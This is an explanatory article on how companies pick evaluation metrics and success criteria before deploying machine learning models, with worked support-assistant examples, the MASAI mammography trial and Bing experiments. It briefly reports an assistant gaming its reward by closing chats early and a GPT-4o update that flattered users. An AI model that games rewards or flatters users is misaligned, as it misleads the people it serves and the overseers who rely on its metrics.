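# Choosing evaluation criteria for deploying machine learning models, and how training objectives diverge from product quality

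## Training objectives, evaluation metrics and product quality

A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into a prediction, a ranking or a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts repeatedly to improve one chosen quantity, the training objective. Companies build such models into spam filters, search engines, shopping recommendations and chat assistants. When engineers finish a new version, someone has to decide whether it should replace the old one. That decision is about product quality, which is how well the deployed system serves its intended purpose, taking its harms and costs into account.

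Teams almost never train a model directly on product quality, because it shows up slowly and is hard to express as a formula. Instead they use proxy metrics, which they measure in place of outcomes that are slow, expensive or impossible to measure. A model can improve on a proxy metric and still serve its users worse.

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant, a language model that answers customers in a chat window. Version A is live, and engineers have built version B. The company measures something different at each stage of deciding whether to replace A with B.

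| Stage | What the company does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a model to predict a large body of text | Training loss, and loss on text kept out of training |
| Post-training | Trains the model further on example answers and rewards | Reward score |
| Offline evaluation | Runs A and B on stored chats and set tasks | Accuracy, pass rate or a grader's score |
| Live experiment | Gives each customer A or B at random | Chats marked resolved, ratings, repeat contacts |
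| After launch | Watches all traffic, and restores A if B does badly | The same measures over time, plus complaints and costs |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a proxy, though the lower ones generally sit closer to what customers want.

### Loss, cross-entropy and log-perplexity

A loss is a penalty for prediction errors, and training loss is the average penalty on the data that the model is learning from. For a language model the prediction concerns text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as one that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

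$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation as taking the negative natural logarithm of each correct token's probability and averaging the results. Log-perplexity is another name for $L$, and perplexity is $e^L$.

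Suppose the text is "Restart the router", and treat each word as one token. The model gives "Restart" a probability of 0.125, then "the" 0.5, then "router" 0.25. The three penalties are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A second model that gives "router" a probability of 0.5 and matches the first elsewhere has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 1.16.

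The loss uses a logarithm partly for convenience. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and as Jurafsky and Martin explain, multiplying enough small numbers together gives a result too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a correct token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

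This calculation gives the same result whether or not restarting the router would fix the customer's problem. Raschka makes the general point that the metric measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but also remarks on how well it still tracks perceived real-world performance.

A low training loss may only mean that the model has memorised its data, so engineers also compute the loss on text kept out of training, called the held-out or validation loss. Jurafsky and Martin recommend at least three separate datasets: a training set, a development set for trying out changes, and a test set to run once or a very few times at the end. The test set is separate from the development set because engineers who repeatedly check the same set and keep the changes that raise the score end up tuning the model to that set. Contamination, where test sentences leak into the training data,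 also makes the score look better than it should. Jurafsky and Martin also want the test set to match the intended use. A system that will transcribe chemistry lectures needs a test on chemistry lectures, and by the same logic a support assistant needs a test on support chats.

A held-out loss is specific to the text used to measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed held-out dataset from the company's own codebase, so the figures strictly measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's code. Comparing them with another company's figures would be hard even on identical text, because developers cut text into tokens differently and the loss is an average per token. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As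 Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this as one of the measure's two obvious problems, the other being that it covers only pretraining.

### Pretraining, post-training and reward models

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, with cross-entropy as the objective. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely tokens, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in fewer bits. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it has been trained to continue text, so given a customer's complaint it might write more complaints instead of a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, nevertheless calls cross-entropy loss an excellent research tool that can forecast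 how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

Post-training is the work done after pretraining to make the base model useful. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses people's judgements of which answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and makes successful attempts more likely. The last two methods train the model to produce answers that score well rather than to predict text, so the pretraining loss cannot measure the result. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that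 gain came from reinforcement learning. Estimates that Lambert reproduces show pretraining falling from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

Many qualities that matter in an answer, like tact or clarity, have no program to check them, and people cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training. A reward model fills the gap. It is a second model, trained to predict human ratings, whose score then becomes a training target for the first. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, set the standard pattern: fine-tune on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons between answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. To turn comparisons into scores, engineers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model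 scores two answers $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The textbook chapter *Reward modeling* describes such models as proxy objectives. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* urges care because human preferences have many dimensions, such as whether an answer solves the problem and how warm it is, and the method reduces them to one number.

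### Offline tests, live experiments and rollback

After training B, the company tests it offline, on stored data or set tasks without real users. It might replay old chats through both versions and have people grade the replies. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish intrinsic metrics from extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic metrics, such as perplexity, measure a model apart from any application, while extrinsic evaluation puts the model into the application and measures how much the application improves. In their view, only extrinsic evaluation can show that a change helps with the task. It also takes a lot of resources, so the less demanding tests usually come first.

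A live experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the version and not from the kind of customer who used it. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a paper from Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) treat such experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change raises user engagement. But each experiment uses up traffic, and in the programme they studied a result took seven days, so engineers need an offline score to choose which candidates to test.

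The offline score for Meta's general assistant depends on several steps between metric and outcome, any of which can fail. A classifier trained on past conversations predicts whether a user will come back for a new session within six hours. Engineers apply it to each candidate model's replies on 4,832 fixed examples, average the predictions, and convert the difference between the old and new models into a forecast of engagement over seven days. If the six-hour return is a poor proxy for the outcome the company cares about, the result is "a precise score for the wrong construct", and no later calibration can repair it. The choice of label also depends heavily on the product. A returning user counts as a success for Meta's assistant, but at a support desk a return often means that the first answer didn't work.

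Companies can limit the damage from a bad choice by releasing new versions gradually. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary release, in which the new version takes perhaps a tenth of live traffic while the old one serves the rest. The system automatically restores the old version if the measurements worsen, and otherwise all traffic moves to the new one. Offline tests find failures that engineers already know to look for, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), and live measurement finds new ones, including those caused by changed inputs.

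Whether live measurement detects a drop in quality still depends on which metrics the company watches. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on LinkedIn's job search, reports that when search quality fell in one incident, a measure of poor relevance rose 40% in a week. The closest behavioural metric, the ratio of jobs dismissed to jobs applied for, barely changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's pre-launch checks included offline evaluations, which it treated as a proxy for usefulness, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good and the users in the test seemed to like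 the update, although some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Two versions of a support assistant

Suppose the support company runs its own A/B test, and 60% of chats are marked resolved under version A and 66% under version B. If the company's overall evaluation criterion, the single measure it uses to judge live experiments, is the share of chats marked resolved, B wins by six points.

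A week later the repeat contacts are in. Of the chats that A marked resolved, 10% led to another contact from the same customer within seven days. For B the figure is 20%. Lasting resolution, the share of all chats marked resolved with no repeat contact within the week, is therefore

$$\text{A: } 0.60 \times 0.90 = 54.0\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.66 \times 0.80 = 52.8\%$$

Per thousand chats, B closes 60 more than A, but 72 more customers come back, so the company would have replaced its assistant with a slightly worse one.

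The misleading number is also much easier to collect. It is available when the chat ends rather than seven days later, and it requires less data. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a six-point gap takes about 1,000 chats per version to detect, while a 1.2-point gap takes roughly 27,000. Lasting resolution is a better but imperfect proxy for product quality, since a customer who gives up and cancels doesn't contact support again either.

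A metric and quality can part ways for at least four reasons, and the assistant could run into any of them:

- The company chose the wrong quantity, counting chats marked resolved when customers wanted their problems to stay solved.
- The test data differ from use, as when the stored chats predate a new product that half of today's customers are asking about.
- Training optimised the metric until it stopped tracking quality, a pattern known as Goodhart's law, so that an assistant rewarded for resolved chats learned to close them early.
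- An average hid a loss for some users, with quicker password resets outweighing worse answers on billing disputes.

These causes can occur together, and the company can't tell from the two percentages for lasting resolution which of them applies. B may have closed chats early because its training rewarded doing so, or it may give worse answers about the new product. To find out, the company would have to look at what B's training rewarded, compare the stored chats with recent ones, and split the results by type of request.

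## What a success criterion must state, and why it is fixed before models are compared

In the support company's experiment, version B scored higher on chats marked resolved but lower on lasting resolution. If the company decides which measure counts after seeing both results, it can justify deploying either version. A success criterion is a written rule for which measured results would justify deploying a model, and it prevents the company from choosing the measure to fit the results only if the company writes it before seeing any.

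### The parts of a criterion

A criterion can be short. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) describe a Bing test of a feature that let advertisers add extra links to their ads. The overall evaluation criterion was to raise average revenue per user without degrading key measures of user engagement. Revenue rose, but the user measures got worse and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the links took up space. A team judging by revenue alone would have declared a win. When Bing showed fewer ads per search to make up for the space, the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

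Stated that briefly, the Bing rule leaves room for argument about how long the test should run, say, or how large a drop in engagement counts as degrading it. A fuller criterion for the support assistant might look like this:

| Part | What the support company writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether version B replaces version A for all customers |
| Users and cases | Everyone who opens a chat during two full weeks, billing disputes included |
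| Unit counted | The customer, counted once, by their first chat in the period |
| Outcome and time window | Lasting resolution: a chat marked resolved, with no further contact from that customer within seven days |
| Baseline | Version A, serving a random half of customers in the same two weeks |
| Smallest difference worth acting on | A gain of two percentage points |
| Guardrails | Chats that end within ten minutes (80% under A): at most two points lower. Cost per chat: at most 10% higher. Personal data shown to the wrong customer: no confirmed case |
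| Rule for mixed results | Deploy B if the 95% confidence interval for the gain in lasting resolution lies wholly above zero and every guardrail holds. Otherwise keep A, even if B gains on lasting resolution and breaks only one guardrail |

The company counts customers rather than chats because one customer's chats tend to resemble each other. Five chats from one angry person hold less information than five chats from five people, so treating them as equal makes the result look more certain than it is. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that standard statistical tests apply directly when the unit analysed is also the unit that the experiment assigns at random. Users can be hard to count too, because many sites recognise people by a browser cookie and so count someone who switches from a phone to a laptop as two users.

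The line about users and cases excludes people whom the change could not have affected. If only 10% of a shop's visitors start the checkout, a test of a new checkout should analyse only those visitors, because the other 90% just add noise. For the assistant, that means analysing customers who open a chat, not everyone with an account.

Choosing the outcome is the hard part. Kohavi and Longbotham want something a company can measure within about two weeks that still predicts whether it will meet its long-term goals. A search engine's share of all searches, for example, can mislead in the short term, even though a larger share is a reasonable goal. If the engine's results get worse, people have to search more often to find an answer, so its share rises for a while, until they leave for a better engine. They prefer to count how often people come back. The seven-day window in the assistant's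 criterion is a similar compromise, since a longer one would catch more repeat contacts but delay every decision.

A and B run at the same time because customers and their problems change from week to week. Comparing this month's B with last month's A would mix those changes with the effect of the new version. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running the test for at least one full week, and longer if users may be reacting to the novelty of a change.

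The company chooses the size of the experiment so that it can detect a two-point gain. If lasting resolution is 54% under A, it needs about 9,700 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56% at the usual 5% significance level. At that size, a measured gain of about 1.4 points is enough to put the confidence interval (the range of true gains that the data leave plausible) above zero. A version could therefore pass the rule even if its true gain is less than two points. To be confident of the full two points, the company would have to require the whole interval to lie above two, which would take a much better model or a much larger test.

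Under this criterion, a model that fails any guardrail is rejected. A company could instead use a weighted sum of its metrics, but it would also have to fix the weights before comparing models.

### Why the criterion comes before the results

The case for fixing the criterion first is an argument with three premises:

1. Any comparison of two models produces many metrics.
2. Chance alone will make some of them favour the new model.
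3. People who built the new model lean towards the reading that favours it.

If all three hold, a criterion chosen after the results are in will overstate how well the new model did.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing hundreds of metrics per experiment, because some give surprising results, but they want the decision to be based on the overall evaluation criterion.

The second is arithmetic. Suppose B is exactly as good as A, and the company tests ten metrics for an improvement, each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false win is

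$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Real metrics overlap. A customer whose problem stays solved, for example, is also more likely to leave a good rating. The chance of at least one false positive among ten typical metrics is therefore usually lower than 40%, though still above 5%. The company could bring it back to about 5% by testing each metric at the 0.5% level, but it would then need nearly twice as many customers to detect the same gain. Naming one primary metric in advance keeps the chance at 5% without requiring more customers.

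How much this matters depends on how often new versions really are better. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve, and they cite a figure of about 10% for the share of Google experiments that led to business changes. The table uses these two rates as the true share of good versions. A good version is assumed to improve one of ten independent metrics, by an amount the test has an 80% chance of detecting, and to leave the other nine unchanged.

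| Share of new versions that are really better | Share of declared wins that are false, one metric named in advance | The same, if a win on any of ten metrics counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 11% | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 81% |

Choosing among candidate models causes the same trouble as choosing among metrics. Suppose engineers build ten candidates, all with a true success rate of 80%, and test each on its own random sample of 1,000 chats. Luck typically moves each measured score about 1.3 points above or below the true rate. If the engineers pick the highest score, they pick the luckiest candidate. On average the winner scores about 81.9%, nearly two points above its true rate, and its score will probably drop on new chats. With a hundred candidates, the winner's score is on average more than three points too high. If the candidates do differ in quality, the top score will often belong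 to one of the better ones, but luck still inflates it. Engineers can avoid this inflation by picking the winner on one set of chats and measuring it on another.

The criterion should also include an end date, so that a company can't stop a test as soon as the result is significant. If a change has no effect, and the company tests it ten times at equal intervals as the data come in, stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

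The third premise is about people, and the evidence for it is less direct. Teams build features because they believe in them, and Kohavi and Longbotham list many companies where that belief was mostly wrong (Netflix, by one account, considered 90% of what it tried to be wrong). This shows that builders are too optimistic about their ideas, which isn't quite the same as misreading results. Still, the premise doesn't require dishonesty. Someone could usually call any of a few metrics out of ten the most important and be sincere, and an engineer who has spent months on B will find it easy to believe in the one where B won.

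The harm comes from seeing the results before choosing the criterion. The document's date matters only because an early date shows that nobody had seen them. An analyst who picks the primary metric late, but without having looked at any comparison of A and B, does no harm. A team that watches B in a pilot for a month has already seen some of the results, even if it writes its criterion before the formal comparison.

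Fixing a criterion early also does not make it a good one. The support company could have chosen the share of chats marked resolved months ahead, followed its rule exactly and still deployed the worse assistant. Writing the rule first protects against luck and wishful interpretation of the results, but it takes separate evidence to show whether the outcome in the rule tracks what customers need.

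### How many customers it takes to rule out a loss

The usual test for a difference is the wrong way to check a guardrail, because failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Suppose the company runs its experiment on 200 customers per version, finds no significant change in the share of chats that end within ten minutes, and concludes that B does no harm. With so few customers, even a measured drop from 80% to 74% would not be significant, so the test could easily have missed a drop of that size.

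A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that B is worse than A by the full margin, here two points, and B passes only if the data rule that out. The number of customers needed per version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share under A, $\delta$ is the margin, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. A one-sided 5% risk of passing a version that is two points worse gives $z_{\alpha} = 1.645$. An 80% chance of passing a version that is exactly as good as A gives $z_{\beta} = 0.842$. Then

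$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}950$$

With 4,950 customers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so B passes if its measured share is no more than about 0.7 points below A's. If A measures 80.0%, B must measure at least about 79.3%. The experiment on lasting resolution already includes 9,700 customers per version, so this guardrail needs no additional customers.

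Whoever signs off on the criterion should know these error rates. A version exactly as good as A will fail one time in five. A version one point worse will pass about a third of the time, which the company has in effect accepted by calling anything under two points acceptable. Tightening the margin to one point would cut that chance to 5% but require about 19,800 customers per version, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. Statistics can give the sample size and error rates for a margin, but someone still has to decide how much slower service the company would accept in exchange for more lasting resolutions.

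### When reading the outputs changes the criterion

All of this assumes that people can state what they want before they see the model's output, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) gives good reason to doubt. In that study, nine practitioners with experience building products on language models developed automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and looked for checks that agreed with the grades.

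The participants' standards changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said of another criterion.

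Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' standards would have settled with more time, because participants were fitting them to the outputs they saw, and any change of model or prompt can restart the process. The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and never deployed their checks. But the observation will be familiar to anyone who has marked exams, and the researchers compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as common errors show up.

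Some of this drift is learning. Nobody can list every way a support assistant might fail, so a team that discovers a new failure by reading replies has improved its criterion. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying. The original rule may have been too strict, but the third premise also predicts that people will loosen a rule to match what the model happens to do, and a person grading a single model's outputs has no good way to tell which has happened.

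Exploration and confirmation can use separate data. The support company could take 1,000 stored chats and set 800 aside unread. Its staff would read both versions' replies to the other 200, with the version names hidden, and revise the criterion as often as they liked. Then they would freeze it and apply it to the 800. The margin of error would be about 12% wider than if they had used all 1,000 chats. That seems a small drawback, and the approach fits what the participants wanted. One of them, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

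That answers most of the objection, but a new kind of failure can still turn up among the 800 chats or after launch, and no sensible company would ignore it just because the criterion left it out. The company can therefore let a late discovery stop a launch but not justify one. Under this rule, OpenAI could have held up the GPT-4o update because of its expert testers' doubts. The company then adds the new failure to the criterion for the next comparison, so each version of the criterion stays fixed for one comparison.

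Companies often use a language model to grade the answers of another, and the grader may not apply the criterion in its prompt, even if the criterion is excellent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of this on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. The researchers reversed the meaning of each grading criterion and left the conversation and answer unchanged, so a grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so for 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked them by hand. A team can run the same test on its own grader before relying on it.

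### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including machine learning software. A manufacturer that retrains its model may have to apply for permission again, which is slow if the model improves several times a year. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer submits a plan with its original application for the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

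The December 2024 edition of the guidance gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles the assistant's criterion. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the monitor catches) to stay within a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance. If a change misses its acceptance criteria, FDA wants the manufacturer to record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

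In one version of the example, the retrained monitor has the same false-alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. Although this could be more valuable than fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can't advertise it under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new claim needs a new application. FDA is treating the discovery as exploratory, and the support company should treat a surprising win on its ninth metric the same way.

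FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. If a company compares it only with the latest version, the product can get worse with each update without breaking the company's rule. Five updates in a row, each just inside a two-point margin, could leave the product almost ten points worse than the original.

The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorized plan binds the manufacturer. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a device may legally count as adulterated or misbranded if its manufacturer departs from the plan. Few software companies face a similar legal consequence, so it is up to their managers to hold them to their criteria.

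### The MASAI mammography trial

The large Swedish MASAI trial applied a criterion of this kind to a real decision. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists' time is scarce. The trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. In the AI group, a system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

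The researchers judged the system by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, rather than by how many cancers it found. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis, and a rise in them would mean that screening was missing more of the cancers that matter. More detections can include slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

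The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), first appeared three days before enrolment began. Its March 2024 version defines success as an interval-cancer rate with AI no more than 20% above the control group's. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that updates clarified the protocol without changing the procedures or analyses. The investigators set the margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, and calculated that enrolling 100,000 women would give at least an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise.

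The researchers also set a minimum cancer detection rate for safety. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they could stop the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 they expected from standard reading. AI-supported screening found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, with 44.3% fewer readings, and the trial continued.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method narrowly met the criterion. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about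 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and people can reasonably disagree about whether nearly halving the reading work would justify that. The researchers chose the 20% margin before they had the data, so they could not have picked it to fit the result.

The trial also produced more favorable results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the full trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a statistically significant rise of 29%. If the researchers had been free to choose their headline result afterwards, the detection rate would have been the obvious choice, but it would not have shown whether finding the extra cancers mattered.

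Fixing the criterion didn't stop others from claiming more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that the technology reduces breast cancer diagnoses by 12% in the years after screening. The 12% comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The registration allowed the word "superior" only for a statistically and clinically significant reduction, which the trial, with a p-value of 0.41, didn't show.

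## Combining several requirements into one release decision

The support company judged each version on one target, lasting resolution, and rejected any that broke a guardrail. It could instead combine its metrics into a weighted sum, or put each version through a series of gates, any of which can block the release. The same results can lead to a different release under each rule.

### Three rules applied to the same results

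Suppose the company has three new candidates, C, D and E, and measures four things about each, including wrong refund promises, where the assistant offers money the company doesn't owe. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the figures have no sampling error.

| Version | Lasting resolution | Chats that end within ten minutes | Cost per chat | Wrong refund promises per 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
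| A (live) | 54% | 80% | 50 cents | 4 |
| C | 61% | 79% | 52 cents | 9 |
| D | 58% | 79% | 54 cents | 4 |
| E | 56% | 80% | 52 cents | 1 |

In the formulas below, $x_i(m)$ is the result of version $m$ on metric $i$, with metrics numbered from left to right. Cost and wrong promises carry a minus sign, so that higher is always better.

A weighted sum multiplies each change from A by a weight and adds up the results:

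$$S(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,[x_i(m) - x_i(A)]$$

The company releases the version with the highest score, if that score is above zero. Suppose its managers weight each point of lasting resolution at 1, each point of chats that end within ten minutes at 0.5, each cent at 0.2 and each wrong promise per 1,000 chats at 0.4. Then C scores 7 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 2.0 = 4.1, D scores 2.7 and E scores 2.8, so the company releases C.

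With one target and guardrails, the company looks for the version with the best lasting resolution among those that stay close enough to A on everything else:

$$\max_m\; x_1(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i(m) \ge x_i(A) - \delta_i \quad \text{for } i = 2, 3, 4$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the largest acceptable worsening. Suppose the company accepts a drop of two percentage points in the share of chats that end within ten minutes, a cost increase of five cents per chat, and one more wrong promise per 1,000 chats. C makes five more wrong promises per 1,000 chats, so the company rejects it. D and E stay within the limits, and D solves more problems, so the company releases D.

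With gates, a version has to reach a fixed level $t_i$ on every metric:

$$\text{release } m \text{ only if } x_i(m) \ge t_i \text{ for every } i$$

The company checks the gates in order. Suppose the first gate allows at most two wrong promises per 1,000 chats. The others require at least 78% of chats to end within ten minutes, a cost of at most 55 cents, and a lasting resolution rate of at least 56%. C and D fail the first gate, so the company doesn't spend money testing them further. E passes all four, so the company releases it.

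The rules disagree partly because their limits differ. With identical limits, guardrails and gates would pass the same versions. But the guardrail rule then selects the passing version that scores best on the target, while gates ignore how far a version beats a limit and so provide no way to choose between two that pass.

Gates can also keep a worse version in use when the live version wouldn't pass them. A, the live version, makes four wrong promises per 1,000 chats, twice what the first gate allows. D makes just as many but solves more problems, yet if E didn't exist, the company would reject D and keep A. Guardrails avoid this by comparing each version with the live one, but they allow whatever harm the live one already does.

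The rules also treat trade-offs differently. A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one metric makes up for any loss on another, at a constant rate. With these weights, one wrong promise cancels four solved problems, and a solved problem is worth five dollars. These rates are uncomfortable to write down, but C's win depends on them. If managers decided that a wrong promise cancels six solved problems, E would beat C by 3.4 to 3.1. Someone with authority over all four metrics has to set the weights.

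Limits are easier to collect, because the finance team can set the cost limit and the lawyers can set the refund limit without agreeing on an exchange rate. But the resulting decisions can be inconsistent. Under the guardrail rule, the company ignores D's four extra cents but would reject D at six, however many problems it solved. Gates treat every metric this way, including the target. They suit requirements that people wouldn't trade away, such as keeping one customer's personal data from another.

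### The Bing search bug

These rules don't help if the company picks the wrong target. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the obvious overall evaluation criteria for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have rewarded broken software.

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, to increase the search engine's share of all searches and its revenue per search, and Microsoft encouraged many projects to pursue them. When a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

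Queries rose because people who got bad results had to search again. Users also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant by comparison with the bad results. Using these two numbers to decide on releases would therefore have led Bing to make its search results worse.

To find a better target, the researchers split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

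$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The total number of queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In a live experiment, the random split fixes the number of users in each group, so user count can't show which version is better. If the groups differ much from their planned sizes, there is probably a bug. Multiplying sessions per user by queries per session gives queries per user.

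That product can mislead. Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. With broken results, the same user might have 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries in each, or about 22 queries. The total has risen by 10% although the user comes back less often.

Queries per session is hard to interpret by itself because it can rise when people struggle to find an answer and fall when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want it to fall only when users still complete their task, but task completion is difficult to detect. Sessions per user is clearer, since satisfied people come back more often, and it became a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion. The researchers would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. They also had to assume that a better experience would eventually attract more users, which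 the experiment itself can't measure.

Sessions per user has a serious practical weakness as a target because it hardly moves. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi models the effect of Bing's experiments on this metric as centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, which puts about 95% of effects within half a percent of zero. A reported gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations out, and Kohavi advises looking for a mistake before celebrating. A team can therefore rarely choose between two ordinary changes by sessions per user alone, and needs other measures that respond faster.

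### Advertising revenue against user experience

Revenue can be the target metric if engagement measures, such as sessions per user, are the guardrails. Bing, which needed to make money, took this approach when it tested extra advertisement links.

Another experiment tested a new layout for advertisement titles, a change that this rule would allow. Kohavi recounts in a book also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that an automatic alert went off within hours because revenue was suspiciously high. Such alerts usually indicate a serious fault, such as charging advertisers twice, but repeated tests confirmed that revenue had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse, though ruling out a loss requires the kind of non-inferiority margin described earlier.

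Judged on revenue alone, the bug would have beaten this layout by 30% to 12%.

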